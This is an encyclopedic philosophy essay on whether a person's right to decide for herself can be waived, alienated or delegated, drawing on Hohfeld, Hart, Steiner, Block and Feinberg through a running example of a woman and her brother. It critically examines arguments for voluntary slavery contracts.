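# Whether the right to decide for oneself can be waived or given away

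## Waiving, alienating and delegating a right

A person's right of self-determination is the right to make the choices that shape their own life, such as what work to do, where and with whom to live, how to spend their money and what to believe. (International lawyers also use the phrase for a people's right to govern itself, which is a separate subject.) Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether a person can give this right up, and in particular whether they can transfer it to somebody else permanently.

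People have long disagreed about whether the right to decide for oneself can be given away. Some defenders of slavery and absolute rule argued that the people enslaved or ruled had agreed to it, and their opponents answered that no such agreement could be valid. The American Declaration of Independence lists life and liberty among "unalienable Rights". The same question now arises about people who let AI systems make their choices for them.

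"Giving up a right" can mean leaving it unused, releasing someone from a duty, losing the right through a crime, or passing it to another person. An objection to one of these may not apply to the others. Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, asked whether someone who believes in an inalienable right to life must reject a right to die. He thought writers had confused the subject for two centuries by failing to distinguish such acts.

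### The elements of a right

Waiving, alienating and delegating a right are usually distinguished using the work of the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, Hohfeld (1913) complained that judges used the word "right" for several legal relations and so drew false conclusions. He distinguished four of these relations: the claim, the liberty, the power and the immunity. Each holds between two people, so each has a counterpart on the other person's side, which he called its correlative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) illustrates all four with the ownership of a computer. Suppose the owner is Ruth, a forty-year-old nurse.

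Ruth has a claim that her neighbour not use the computer. The correlative of this claim is the neighbour's duty to Ruth to leave it alone. She also has a liberty to use the computer herself, which means only that she has no duty not to. The correlative of this liberty is the absence of any claim by others that she refrain. Hohfeld called a liberty a "privilege" and had to coin the term "no-right" for its correlative.

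A liberty need not come with a claim, though people easily assume it does. Hohfeld imagined the owners of a shrimp salad telling a man that he may eat it if he can, but that they do not agree to keep out of his way. The man wrongs nobody if he eats the salad, and an owner who grips the dish so hard that he cannot get at the food does not wrong him.

The other two elements, powers and immunities, concern changes to claims and liberties. A power is the ability to change someone's rights and duties by choosing to. Ruth can waive her claim by telling the neighbour he may use the computer. She can also abandon the computer, or transfer her claim to a buyer by selling it. Anyone whose position she can change in this way has what Hohfeld called a liability, which in his usage implies neither debt nor fault. An immunity is protection from such changes. The neighbour cannot make Ruth's computer someone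 else's property by selling it. He has a disability, the lack of a power, and Ruth has the matching immunity.

Philosophers often call these powers normative, to distinguish them from physical and mental abilities. Hohfeld warned that the word "power", borrowed from the physical world, had misled lawyers. A thief who can carry off Ruth's computer has no power to make it his own, while Ruth can sell it even when she is in hospital and can't reach it.

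### Self-determination as a cluster

Most of the rights people ordinarily name are bundles of these elements. *The Puzzle of Inalienable Rights* (Pino 2024) describes each bundle as having a core, without which the right would disappear, and a surrounding "protective perimeter" of elements that help the holder enjoy the core. Pino's subject is legal rights, and he leaves open whether his analysis also applies to moral ones. Hohfeld's four elements do apply to moral rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses them to analyze moral claims that don't depend on a contract or statute, such as a child's claim against abuse.

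The right of self-determination is a large bundle of rights, some of which concern work. Suppose Ruth is wondering whether to leave her job at the hospital. She has a liberty to leave and a liberty to stay. She needs both to have a choice, because even a person with a duty to stay has a liberty to stay. Feinberg calls a right that includes both liberties a discretionary right. In his example, a discretionary right to go to Boston is also a right to stay at home.

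Ruth also has claims, for instance that her employer not threaten her and that her family not lock her in. She has the power to resign, accept a post, or promise a friend that she will wait until the summer. And she has an immunity, since nobody else can accept a post in her name unless she lets them. Her rights over her home, money and marriage follow the same pattern. Belief fits less well, because nobody can acquire a belief by signing an agreement, although Ruth can still have claims against people who try to force beliefs on her.

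The dispute is over whether the bundle also contains a power over the bundle itself. As Pino explains, a claim always holds against someone else, but a person can have or lack a power with respect to her own rights. Ruth may have the power to hand her other powers to someone and be left without them. Anyone who calls the right inalienable holds that she instead has a disability, meaning that she cannot give those powers away even if she decides to. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, reads Feinberg's idea of personal sovereignty as allowing people to waive or transfer nearly all of their rights of autonomy. Whether Ruth has this power depends partly on whether one thinks rights are for controlling other people's duties (the will theory) or for protecting the holder's interests (the interest theory).

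### Not using, waiving, alienating, forfeiting and delegating

Suppose now that Ruth has an elder brother, Martin, and that she is inclined to leave hard decisions to him.

The least a patient can do with a right is not use it, as when she is free to leave the hospital but stays. No one's duties have changed, and she can change her mind tomorrow. In ordinary speech, even this can be called waiving a right. Feinberg writes that he can "happily waive" his right to go to Boston by going to Chicago instead, but in the stricter sense of the word he has not waived it, because he has released nobody from a duty.

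To waive a right is to release others from a duty they owe you, for one occasion or for longer, without passing the right to anyone. Ruth waives a claim when she tells Martin that he may read her letters. Waiver is unilateral, so Martin need not accept anything. It also places Ruth under no new obligation. Martin gains a liberty to read the letters but not Ruth's claim against everyone else, and he cannot let a third person read them.

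To alienate a right is to give it up so that another person gains it, or gains authority over the giver. Alienation is therefore bilateral, and it puts the giver under a new obligation. If Ruth alienates to Martin the right to decide where she works, he gains authority over her and she owes it to him to go where he says. The giver has no power to take the right back while the arrangement lasts, but the arrangement need not be permanent. A landlord who lets a flat for a year, for example, cannot move back in after three months but can when the year is up.

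Abandonment falls between waiver and alienation. Hohfeld notes that when an owner abandons an object, she ends her own rights in it and other people gain a power to make it theirs. Self-determination has no close parallel. If Ruth announced that she was giving up every claim against interference and named no recipient, other people would be at liberty to push her about, but none of them would gain authority to choose her job. Her announcement would be closer to a reckless waiver than to alienation.

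People can also lose rights without meaning to. To forfeit a right is to lose it through one's own fault, and Feinberg points out that Locke and Blackstone thought some natural rights, including the right to life, could be forfeited but not alienated. The two positions are consistent, though harsh together. In a passage presented with commentary in Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2024* (2024), Locke argues that nobody can give another person power over his own life, because he has no power to take it himself. But if a man has forfeited his life by an act that deserves death, Locke says his captor does him no injury by delaying his death and keeping him in service. So although convicts lose much of their choice over home and work, it does not follow that an innocent person could sign those choices away.

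A right can be inalienable, meaning that its holder cannot give it away, even if other people may sometimes override it in an emergency. Feinberg describes a hiker who breaks into a locked cabin in a blizzard, eats the owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm. The hiker acts rightly but still owes the owner compensation, which would make little sense if the owner had no right in the matter.

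The last of the five is delegation, in which one person lets another decide for her but keeps the power to overrule him and to end the arrangement. On Hohfeld's analysis of agency, when a principal appoints an agent, the agent gains powers, such as to sell her property or make contracts that bind her, and she comes under a liability to have her position changed by what he does. Delegation therefore goes further than waiver. If Ruth permits Martin to read her letters, he can do something that would otherwise wrong her, but if she authorizes him to sign her lease, he can give her a duty to pay rent. She has still not alienated her right, since she can withdraw the authority.

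### What it means for a right to be inalienable

In *Inalienable Rights*, McConnell (2000) points out that rights normally restrain other people, whereas an inalienable right seems to restrain the person who has it, because even her consent does not justify others in encroaching on it. Pino finds that the term "inalienable" covers two different restraints.

In the first sense, the holder cannot give up possession of the right, meaning she lacks the power to extinguish its core. In the second sense, she cannot give up its exercise or enjoyment, so she must take the benefit. For example, if possession of the right to a minimum wage is inalienable, a worker cannot cancel her employer's duty to pay at least the legal minimum. If its exercise is inalienable, she is not at liberty to accept less, and she may even have to sue an employer who pays less. Similarly, if the right to maternity leave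 is inalienable in the first sense, a pregnant employee cannot sign away her claim to the leave, though she may decide not to take it. If it is inalienable in the second sense, she has to apply for the leave and take it.

Pino argues that only the first sense describes a right. A person who must accept a benefit and insist on getting it has a set of duties, and calling them a right makes a burden sound like an advantage. Feinberg calls such sets of duties mandatory rights, and his main example is the schooling of children. He thinks a duty can also be a benefit that people demand as their due. Jury service, for example, is a chore to those summoned, but citizens who are excluded from it see it as their right. He finds the notion offensive, however, when applied to competent adults. Pino and Feinberg differ mainly over whether such a set of duties should be called a right.

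The second sense has an absurd result for self-determination. The right is a right to choose, so a person who had to exercise it on every occasion could never let anyone choose for her. Ruth, for example, could not let Martin choose a restaurant. On Pino's analysis, she would also have a duty to react against interference and no power to release others from their duty not to interfere. The first sense is far easier to believe. Pino draws a comparison with privacy, which people can regard as inalienable and still give interviews or publish memoirs. A person who cannot give up possession of a right can still waive it and, it seems, delegate it.

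Inalienability can also be strong or weak. In the strong form, the holder has no power to give the right up, so trying to do so leaves everyone's rights and duties unchanged. In the weak form, she has the power to give it up but a duty not to. Her act is then valid in principle, but she may still have some protection against its effects. For example, a court might refuse to enforce it or might award her money.

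A person can have a power and also a duty not to use it. Hohfeld described an ordinary case, in which a landowner promises Y that he will never sell to Z, and then sells to Z. The sale is valid because the promise left him the power to sell and removed only his liberty, as against Y, to use it. If self-determination is inalienable in the weak form, Ruth wrongs someone, or perhaps fails in a duty to herself, by giving Martin authority over her, but he does gain some. If it is inalienable in the strong form, he gains none, and she may ignore him when he tells her to move to Aberdeen.

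### Four arrangements between Ruth and Martin

The table lists four ways Ruth might involve her brother in her decisions, ordered from the one in which she loses no power to the one in which she loses all of it.

| Arrangement | What Martin may do | Can Ruth overrule him? | Can Ruth end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommend | There is nothing to overrule | Whenever she likes |
| Revocable delegation | Decide and act for her in matters that she chooses | Yes | Whenever she likes |
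| Fixed-term surrender | Decide for her in one stated field, here her work, for two years | Not in that field | Not before the two years are up |
| Lifelong surrender | Decide everything for her | No | Never |

If Martin only advises Ruth, she keeps every power she had. He may tell her to take the post in Aberdeen, but she is free to refuse. If she always followed his advice for thirty years, she might lose the habit of thinking for herself, but her rights, powers and duties in Hohfeld's sense would not change, so she would still have no duty to obey him.

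Even a revocable delegation changes the parties' legal positions. Suppose Ruth authorises Martin to find her a flat in Aberdeen and sign the lease. He now has a power to bind her, and she has the matching liability. She keeps the power to choose a flat herself, to reject the one he likes before he signs, and to dismiss him. But she cannot undo a lease that he signed yesterday, because the landlord now has contractual claims against her. Revocation applies only to future acts, so a delegation that she can end at any moment may still leave her with obligations that outlast it.

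In a fixed-term surrender, Ruth gives up the power to dismiss Martin. For two years he decides where she works, and she is bound to go there. She keeps her powers over her home, her money, her friendships and anything else outside the stated field, and she has a claim against Martin that he stay within it. When the term ends, she regains the full power to choose her work. This is the first of the four arrangements that counts as alienation.

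How completely she has lost the power to leave depends on how one understands an irrevocable commitment, and Hohfeld disagreed about this with Christopher Langdell, an earlier writer on contracts. In Hohfeld's example, an owner offers to sell land worth $15,000 for $10,000. The buyer has a power, worth about $5,000, to bind the owner by accepting, but the owner can destroy that power by withdrawing the offer. Langdell thought an irrevocable offer impossible, so he held that even an owner who had made a binding promise to keep the offer open for a set period could still withdraw it and would merely owe damages. Hohfeld replied that the buyer holds an irrevocable power for that period, and that the owner is under a liability he cannot extinguish.

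Ruth's two-year arrangement with Martin could follow either Langdell's pattern or Hohfeld's. On Langdell's, she has the power to end it after six months, but doing so is a breach, and she must pay Martin for what he loses. On Hohfeld's, she still has a duty to work where he sends her after she walks out, and each day she stays home is a new breach. Only Hohfeld's pattern is alienation, because under it Ruth lacks the power to take her right back before the two years are up. Many contracts described as irrevocable may be closer to Langdell's pattern. The size of the payment then matters a good deal, because if Ruth could never raise the money, she would have a legal power but no means of using it.

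Philosophers call the fourth arrangement a slavery contract. Ruth agrees to obey Martin in everything, for life, with no way out, and keeps no power over her own choices. She cannot overrule him, dismiss him, replace him with a kinder master or buy back her freedom unless he allows it. She can still physically run away, but that ability is not a power in Hohfeld's sense, and if the contract is valid, she wrongs Martin by using it. She may also keep a few immunities. Pino observes that a slave has several, since the slave arguably cannot inherit or receive gifts, but on the interest theory these hardly count as rights, because they do the slave no good.

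A defender of the contract could say that Ruth keeps her right of self-determination and has only promised never to use it. Pino's distinction allows this reply, because he accepts that people can commit themselves not to exercise a right while "nominally" holding it. The description is reasonable when the promise covers a single field for two years. But if the promise covers everything for life, Ruth has the right in name only, since she could not use it for the rest of her life.

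## The view that every right can be given up

Ruth's lifelong contract with Martin binds her only if she had the power to make it. Some philosophers think she did, because they think a person can give up any right she holds. They give two arguments. The conceptual argument is that having a right means controlling what somebody else must do, and a person who could never release the other from that duty would lack that control. The moral argument is that people own themselves and owners may dispose of what they own. Many libertarians find both attractive, but the arguments rest on different premises, and a person can accept either without the other.

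### Rights as control over another's duty

The conceptual argument starts from the will theory. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the theory its best-known modern form, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of a right-holder as "a small scale sovereign". In his essay *Legal Rights*, Hart explained that a right-holder with full control over another person's duty can cancel it or leave it standing. If the other person breaks the duty, she can sue him or do nothing, and if he then owes her compensation, she can collect it or excuse him from paying. Ruth has all of this control over her neighbour's duty to leave her computer alone.

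The theory distinguishes people who have rights from people who merely stand to gain. Hart's example was a man who promises a friend to look after the friend's elderly mother. The mother benefits, but only the friend can release the man from his promise, so Hart concluded that the friend has the right.

Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, holds a strict form of the theory. A person has a claim as a right if and only if she can both waive the matching duty and demand its performance, at her sole discretion. He applies the same test to immunities. So if Ruth has no power to accept less than the minimum wage, then on Steiner's account she has no right to it, because she does not control her hospital's duty to pay it, even though she receives the money.

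If this view is correct, "unwaivable right" is a contradiction in terms. Critics reply that some of our most important rights seem to be unwaivable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia gives the right not to be enslaved as an example. A strict will theorist can answer that such protections exist and are important, but that the critics are mistaken to call them rights.

Other versions of the theory are looser. The American philosopher Carl Wellman described a right as a "defining core" surrounded by associated elements that may be present in some cases and not in others. On this kind of view, a person who cannot waive a duty might still have enough control to count as a right-holder, for example because only she can decide whether to sue. Wellman also distinguished the will theory from the "choice" theory of rights. Frydrych (2019), in *What Is the Will Theory of Rights?*, rejects that distinction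 but points out that versions of the will theory differ in scope, which matters more here. Some cover only legal rights or only moral ones, and some cover only claims. A version that covers only claims leaves open whether powers and immunities must be waivable, although much of the right of self-determination consists of them.

Hart himself retreated from the general theory. Pino lists him among the will theorists who conceded that their theory could not account for inalienable rights. Hart thought it fitted ordinary private law, where people sue, settle and release one another from obligations, but fitted constitutional rights badly. These rights protect citizens against the legislature, largely through immunities, and Hart thought their point was to secure things that everyone needs.

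Hart also saw that an immunity need not be a right. In his example, cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia, a city council has no power to award you a pension, so you have an immunity against its awarding you one, but nobody would say you have a right against receiving it. Something more must make an immunity a right, and for constitutional immunities Hart did not think it was the holder's control. This is a large concession here, because Ruth's protection against other people accepting jobs in her name is also an immunity, and it is at least as basic as many constitutional ones.

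Sreenivasan (2005), in *A Hybrid Theory of Claim-Rights*, wrote that will theorists had no satisfactory answer to the objection from inalienable rights, or to the objection that infants and other people who cannot exercise control also have rights. He proposed that a claim-right gives its holder as much control over another's duty as is good for her. On this proposal, someone who would be better off without the power to waive a duty can lack that power and still have the right.

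### Steiner's argument from Hohfeld's scheme

A definition of "right" can't settle much by itself, since opponents may reject it. In *Directed Duties and Inalienable Rights* (2013), Steiner sought an argument they would have to accept by trying to derive the impossibility of inalienable rights from Hohfeld's scheme, which both sides use. Biasetti observed in *Infinite Regress and Hohfeld* (2015) that such an "impossibility theorem" could break the deadlock between the will theory and the interest theory.

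Kurki (2016), in *Hohfeldian Infinities*, quotes the central passages of Steiner's argument. Suppose Red has a duty not to assault Blue, and Blue has the matching claim. If Blue cannot release Red from this duty even by consenting to the assault, her claim looks inalienable. In Hohfeld's terms, Blue has a disability, meaning that she lacks the power to waive the duty.

Every disability has an immunity as its correlative, so if Blue is unable to waive Red's duty, somebody must hold an immunity against her waiving it. Steiner thinks Blue cannot hold it herself, because correlative positions always belong to two different people and nobody has rights against herself. He gives the immunity to a third person, Green. If Green can waive it, he can free Blue from her disability, and she will then be able to waive Red's duty. Steiner concludes that her right was alienable.

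Suppose instead that Green cannot waive his immunity. Then Green also has a disability, so yet another person must hold the corresponding immunity. Steiner brings in Black and then Purple, and asks the same question about each. He argues that if the series stops, it stops with someone who can waive an immunity. That person's waiver enables the person before them to waive, and so on back to Blue, in what Steiner calls a waiver chain.

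Steiner sees two difficulties if the series never stops. The first is practical, since finding out whether Blue's right has been waived would mean inspecting an endless list of powers and disabilities, and there are too few people and too little time to do it. The second is a contradiction. Disabilities and immunities come in pairs, so there must be equally many of each. But everyone who has an immunity also has a disability, while Blue has a disability and no immunity, so there would be one fewer immunity than disabilities. Steiner thinks the only way out is to admit that all rights are alienable.

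Even if one accepts every step of Steiner's waiver chain, its conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the chain stops at Green. Green could then give Blue the power to release Red, but it does not follow that Blue can release him today, or that she could ever do so without Green's help. Similarly, parliament could repeal a minimum-wage law, and Ruth could then agree to work for less, but she has no such power until it does. People who call her claim to the minimum wage inalienable usually mean that she cannot end it by her own decision, and Steiner's argument does not show that she can.

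### The replies of Simmonds, Biasetti and Kurki

Steiner had published a similar argument in *An Essay on Rights* in 1994, and the legal philosopher Nigel Simmonds answered it a year later. Kurki considers Simmonds's reply sufficient to show where the argument goes wrong, but Biasetti (2015), in *Completezza e ricorsività nei sistemi normativi hohfeldiani*, calls it confused in some respects and penetrating in others. Simmonds, Kurki and Biasetti all reject the argument, though Kurki and Biasetti disagree about how serious a problem the endless series is.

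Kurki first objects that Steiner gives the immunity to the wrong person. An immunity protects its holder's own position, and the position at issue here is the relation between Red and Blue. If Blue cannot change this relation, the positions protected from her are Red's and her own. Green may have or lack a power to change the relation, but he cannot have an immunity against Blue's changing it, because he is not a party to it.

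So Blue has an immunity against herself. Steiner rules this out, but Kurki thinks it follows from the fact that people can change their own positions, for instance by making a promise or giving away a book, which Kurki thinks nobody should deny. People who can do this have powers over themselves. If a person can have a power over herself, she can also lack one, and that lack is a disability with a matching immunity. Once Blue has her immunity back, the numbers match and the contradiction disappears.

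Steiner could ask whether Blue can waive her immunity against herself. If she can, her claim against Red is alienable in two steps. But Hohfeld's scheme doesn't imply that she can. A strict will theorist may say that an immunity she cannot waive is not a right, but then the dispute is again about the definition of a right, which Steiner's argument was supposed to avoid. Hart's pension example gives a reason to separate the question of whether someone has an immunity from the question of whether it is a right, because the immunity it describes exists whether or not anyone would call it a right. Red likewise has an immunity against being released from his duty not to assault Blue, which he would be unlikely to claim as a right.

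The second objection concerns the endless series. Biasetti and Kurki both distinguish a regress from a recursion. In a vicious regress, one cannot establish the first fact without a second, or the second without a third, so nothing is ever established. In a recursion, one starts with a fact and generates further facts from it by a rule. Both illustrate this with the Fibonacci sequence, which begins with 1 and 1, and in which each later number is the sum of the two before it. The sequence is endless, but one can know that its fifth number is 5 without completing it.

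Hohfeldian positions build up in the same way. Red's duty not to assault Blue comes first. One can then ask who has the power to change that duty, who can change that power, and so on. In Kurki's example, a traffic officer can order a driver to stop, the police commissioner can end the officer's power by firing him, and the mayor may be able to fire the commissioner. The driver's duty to stop does not depend on anyone tracing the series beyond the mayor.

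The series also grows quickly. By Kurki's count, a system of *P* people has *P*ⁿ⁻¹ relations at level *n* concerning one original duty. With only Red, Blue and Green, the first four levels have one, three, nine and twenty-seven relations. Each person either has or lacks the power to change each relation on the level below, and both cases count as relations in Hohfeld's scheme.

The number of levels does not depend on whether Blue can waive Red's duty. If she can, one may still ask who could take away her power to waive it, who could take away that person's power, and so on. A system in which every right is alienable has as many levels as a system in which none is. Steiner therefore cannot avoid an infinite number of levels by denying that any right is inalienable.

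Biasetti thinks the infinite series of powers still makes Hohfeld's scheme a poor description of real legal systems. People exercise a power by performing some act, such as signing a form or saying a set of words, and the number of available acts is finite. If a system contained infinitely many powers, people would have to exercise infinitely many of them through a single act. The more radical of the two remedies he suggests changes Hohfeld's logic. Hohfeld assumed that a person always has either a given position or its opposite, such as a duty to do something or a liberty not to do it. Biasetti would say only that a person cannot have both, which leaves room for matters the rules do not cover and removes the need for an infinite series.

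His other remedy keeps the scheme and adds a rule that settles all the levels together. Under the first clause of his example, nobody can reduce themselves or anyone else to slavery. Under the second, nobody has any power over the resulting rights and duties, and under the third, nobody has the power to repeal any of the three clauses. Kurki, who sees no problem to remedy, makes a similar point with an imaginary constitutional amendment against torture. A short rule can cover infinitely many positions by using words such as "nobody" and "every", so no one has to check them individually.

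Biasetti admits that this works only if a rule can forbid its own repeal. One may doubt that any human law can, since a later parliament or a revolution may ignore the prohibition. But for Ruth to be unable to enslave herself, she need only lack the power while the law is in force, even if it could later be repealed. The difficulty is smaller still for a moral right, unless one thinks that somebody has the authority to repeal moral principles.

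In *Immunities as Mere Propositions About the Law*, Duarte (2024) argues that legal systems never confer immunities on anyone and that the word merely describes what follows when somebody lacks a power. If he is right, Steiner's series stops at its first step, because Blue's inability to waive Red's duty adds nothing that Green or anyone else could waive. But his position is also awkward for some defenders of inalienable rights. Pino notes that the holder of such a right can be described either as having a disability, which is the opposite of a right, or as having an immunity against herself, which is a right. He compares the choice to calling a glass half empty or half full. On Duarte's view, only the first description describes a real position.

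Steiner's impossibility argument fails, then, mainly because he gives Green an immunity that belongs to Blue and Red. Hohfeld's scheme allows a person to have a claim that she cannot waive. Defenders of the will theory would deny that such a claim is a right, but they need a different argument to show this.

### From waiving a duty to accepting a master

Even if the will theory is right, it would not be enough to let Ruth make a slavery contract. In the passage Kurki quotes, Steiner treats "waivable" and "alienable" as synonyms, but they differ. If Ruth agrees to box with Martin, she waives his duty not to hit her during the match without giving him the authority over her that a slavery contract would.

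The will theory requires that Ruth be able to release Martin from his duty, but not that she be able to give him the power to decide, for the rest of her life, when he may hit her. Hart's image of the sovereign also leaves this open, since a monarch may control everything in her kingdom and yet have no power under its constitution to abdicate. A theory that ties rights to control explains why a person must be able to use her control in different ways, but it gives no obvious reason why she must be able to end it.

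A strict will theorist can also think slavery contracts wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes doing wrong from wronging somebody. A rich person who gives nothing to charity may do wrong, but she didn't owe the money to any particular poor person. Similarly, a will theorist can say that Martin has a duty not to keep a slave, even a consenting one, and that the police may stop him if he tries. Since Ruth cannot release him from this duty, he doesn't violate a right of hers by breaching it. The contract can therefore be void although none of her rights is inalienable.

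If Ruth runs away after ten years, this position makes it hard to explain why Martin should owe her in particular an apology and perhaps compensation. People usually owe these to someone they have wronged, but on this view Martin has done wrong without wronging Ruth. Many people would take that as a reason to reject the will theory, but it is not a reason to enforce the contract.

A person can also reject the will theory and still defend slavery contracts. She may believe that rights protect interests, and that some people have a strong interest in being able to make such contracts. Steiner argues that libertarians cannot accept the interest theory, since it would allow others to exercise a person's rights for her own good. He may be right, but this explains only why a libertarian would want to be a will theorist. To conclude that Ruth may sell herself, he also needs a premise about who owns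 Ruth.

### Selling what one owns

Libertarians generally hold that each person owns herself. Steiner describes a self-owner as "the owner-occupier of his/her body" and holds that she owns all of her labour that she has not contracted away. Robert Nozick briefly discussed a consequence of this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known philosophical defence of libertarianism. He concluded that a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery.

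Nozick added that the same system would let a person bind himself permanently never to sell himself. On this view a person's freedom starts out alienable, but he can choose to make it inalienable. This is consistent, but it means that even a defender of full alienability accepts that some people may lack the power to sell themselves. Their inability would differ from the usual kind only because they had brought it about.

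The economist Block (2003), in *Toward a Libertarian Theory of Inalienability*, offers a longer defence. He had argued for voluntary slavery since 1970 and knew of no libertarian writer except Nozick who agreed with him. He criticises libertarians who would let people sell most things but not themselves. He argues that someone owns a thing only to the extent that she can sell it. So if Ruth owns her liberty, the law should let her dispose of it, even though she will no longer own it afterwards.

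Block's main example is a poor man whose child has a fatal disease that can be cured for a million dollars. A rich man has long wanted the father as a slave, to order about and even kill if he disobeys, and is willing to pay that price. The father values his child's life far above his own freedom and wants to accept. If freedom is inalienable, however, he cannot sell it. The rich man knows that the father could run away the next day and the police would protect him, so he doesn't pay, and the child goes without the cure.

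The case is effective because inalienability usually looks like a protection, but here it harms the father by denying him a legal power that would make him better off by his own standards. The case also shows why defenders of slavery contracts care about enforcement. A promise of obedience that the father could withdraw at any time would be worth very little to the buyer.

However, the case supports lifelong slavery less than it supports large sales of labour. The father needs a million dollars. He might raise it through a loan, or by agreeing to work for the rich man for a fixed number of years, and he would keep his life and some prospect of freedom. Block has to stipulate that the rich man will accept nothing less than a slave. One might also think the example reveals a fault in a society that lets a child's treatment depend on such a sale. Block can reply that neither point helps the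 father if no one else offers him the money.

Block's opponents object that a slave who must obey every order and can own nothing against his master's will cannot be paid for becoming one. As soon as the father is a slave, his master can order him to hand back the million dollars. Block, who traces this objection through the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard to Rousseau, replies that the father could give the money to the doctor the moment the contract takes effect, or the contract could forbid the master to ask for a refund. Even if neither safeguard were available, he says, the example would show only that the father had made a foolish bargain.

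If the master may not demand the money back, as the second reply holds, the slave has a claim against him, and Block admits that the arrangement is then not "full" slavery. To enforce that claim when the master breaks his word, the slave would need access to a court, or a friend with authority to go there for him. A contract that reliably gives the slave something in return therefore has to leave him some rights, which makes it a little less total than the lifelong surrender that Ruth offers Martin. The first reply avoids this result only when someone else receives the price before the master can reclaim it.

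A more basic weakness is the assumption that whoever owns something can sell it. People often own things they cannot sell. Someone with a non-transferable train ticket may use it, refuse it to others or throw it away. Block would say that this person owns the ticket only in part. He can define full ownership to include the power to sell, but then the claim that Ruth fully owns herself already assumes that she can sell herself. If "own" has a more ordinary meaning, she may own herself without having that power. Block needs a further reason to think that she can sell herself as an owner can sell a house.

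The premise of self-ownership needs a defence as well. Steiner, who accepts it, points out that if people own what they make, parents would seem to own their children. The seventeenth-century royalist Sir Robert Filmer drew a similar conclusion. He held that God made Adam and gave him ownership of the human species, which passed down through the male line to some living monarch, the only self-owner. Steiner answers that parents make a child partly out of genetic information, a natural resource that no person made, and that a rule about natural resources can make the parents' rights expire when the child grows up. He thinks that simply declaring that everybody owns herself would leave no principled answer to the question of who owns a person's labour.

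Steiner also describes it as a conceptual truth that owners cannot be owned. This does not prevent Ruth from selling herself to Martin, but once she became his property, she would no longer own anything, including whatever he paid her. Self-ownership could therefore give her the power to make the contract only if using that power once could destroy all her ownership.

Even Block thinks that some things cannot be sold. A person cannot sell a square circle, and friendship given only for money is usually not true friendship. Nobody can hand over control of her own sneezing either, but Block suggests that she can "sell" it by agreeing to pay a dollar each time she sneezes. This resembles Langdell's view of an irrevocable offer, since the buyer gets money if what was promised does not happen. Ruth could give up her choice of what to believe only in this limited sense, for example by agreeing to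 pay Martin whenever she doubts his opinions.

Rothbard argued that a person cannot transfer her will, and others say the same of moral responsibility. Block considers these common objections beside the point because a slavery contract is about bodies. If the police find a master using force to keep a slave on his plantation, they have to decide whether to stop him, and Block thinks the slave's earlier signature makes the force permissible. He calls the servitude voluntary even after the slave has changed his mind, since the slave agreed in advance to punishment for disobedience. Much of the case for full alienability depends on the claim that earlier consent still justifies force after the slave has changed his mind. Someone can agree that Ruth's consent permits Martin to order her about while she consents, but deny that it permits him to drag her back once she has left.

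### Feinberg's doubts about consent

Feinberg accepted more of this view than most opponents of slavery contracts do. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he modelled a competent adult's autonomy on a nation's sovereignty. A nation may govern itself badly without giving its neighbours a right to take over, and Feinberg thought that other people likewise may not overrule a person's decisions about her own life simply because they know what is good for her. He included the decision to live under someone else's command.

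Feinberg did require that the decision be voluntary enough to count as hers. He held that the state may stop a person from harming herself when her choice is not voluntary enough, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. He called this soft paternalism, and he thought the standard should be higher when a choice is riskier or can't be undone. If Ruth is tired and a little drunk, she can still validly lend Martin twenty pounds, but she can't validly sign away the rest of her life.

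A slavery contract ranks highest on both scales because it covers everything and never ends. The state would have to make sure that Ruth was not deceived, depressed, threatened or desperate, and that she understood what a lifetime of obedience would be like. Feinberg thought such tests would be cumbersome and expensive and would still go wrong. If the state approved a contract by mistake, someone who had never really chosen slavery would be enslaved, while a mistaken refusal would only frustrate an unusual wish. The state may therefore treat every such contract as insufficiently voluntary and refuse to enforce it.

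Block's father is a hard case for this approach. He is clear-headed and well informed, and he has an excellent reason to sign, but he is desperate and the buyer is exploiting this. Feinberg discussed a similar case, in which a millionaire offers to pay for a dying child's operation if the child's mother becomes his mistress. He thought the offer could coerce the mother even though it gave her an option she had not had before. If he was right, the father's consent may not be good enough for a lifelong contract, even if it would be for a smaller sacrifice.

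Feinberg's argument has the advantage of not requiring the state to know better than Ruth how she should live. Its weakness is that it depends on how reliably consent can be tested. Hospitals already examine people who offer to give a kidney to a stranger, and they accept some of them. Kidney donation is different in that a donor may withdraw until the operation and the surgeon gains no authority over her afterwards. Still, these examinations suggest that officials can sometimes judge consent to a serious and permanent loss well enough to act on it. As such methods become more reliable, Feinberg has less reason to refuse everybody.

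The argument also does not make self-determination inalienable. Suppose Ruth considers the contract for five years, takes independent advice, has no debts, and satisfies every psychiatrist who examines her. A court may still reject Martin's claim, because it applies one rule to all such contracts. But if Ruth is sovereign over her own life and her consent is voluntary, Feinberg has given no reason to think she lacked the moral power to bind herself. When she leaves, Martin could say that she has wronged him, even though no court will make her return. Anyone who thinks he would have no complaint needs an objection that applies even to fully voluntary consent.

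## The view that some rights protect interests too important to give up

One might say that freedom from slavery matters so much to a person that Ruth keeps her protection whatever she signs, even if her consent is fully voluntary. This view usually rests on the interest theory of rights, the main rival of the will theory. Interest theorists hold that rights exist to further the interests of the people who have them, and that a person's interests are whatever makes her life go better for her. Jeremy Bentham gave the first modern statement of the theory, and its best-known recent defenders are the legal philosophers Neil MacCormick, Joseph Raz and Matthew Kramer.

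### MacCormick, Raz and Kramer

MacCormick thought that giving every member of a class a right to some treatment presupposes that the treatment is good for each of them "in all normal circumstances". Wenar (2005) quotes this formula in *The Nature of Rights* and explains why it needs the qualification. An heir has a right to an inheritance even if it brings more trouble than it is worth.

MacCormick used the unwaivable right not to be enslaved as a counterexample to the will theory. Wenar points out that a strict will theorist has to say you have a right not to have your left foot touched with a feather, because you can waive that claim, but no right against being tortured to death, because the law does not let you waive that one. MacCormick also observed that people usually think a right is stronger if its holder cannot waive it. Sreenivasan thinks will theorists cannot explain this, since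 on their view losing the power to waive a duty removes some of what makes the claim a right.

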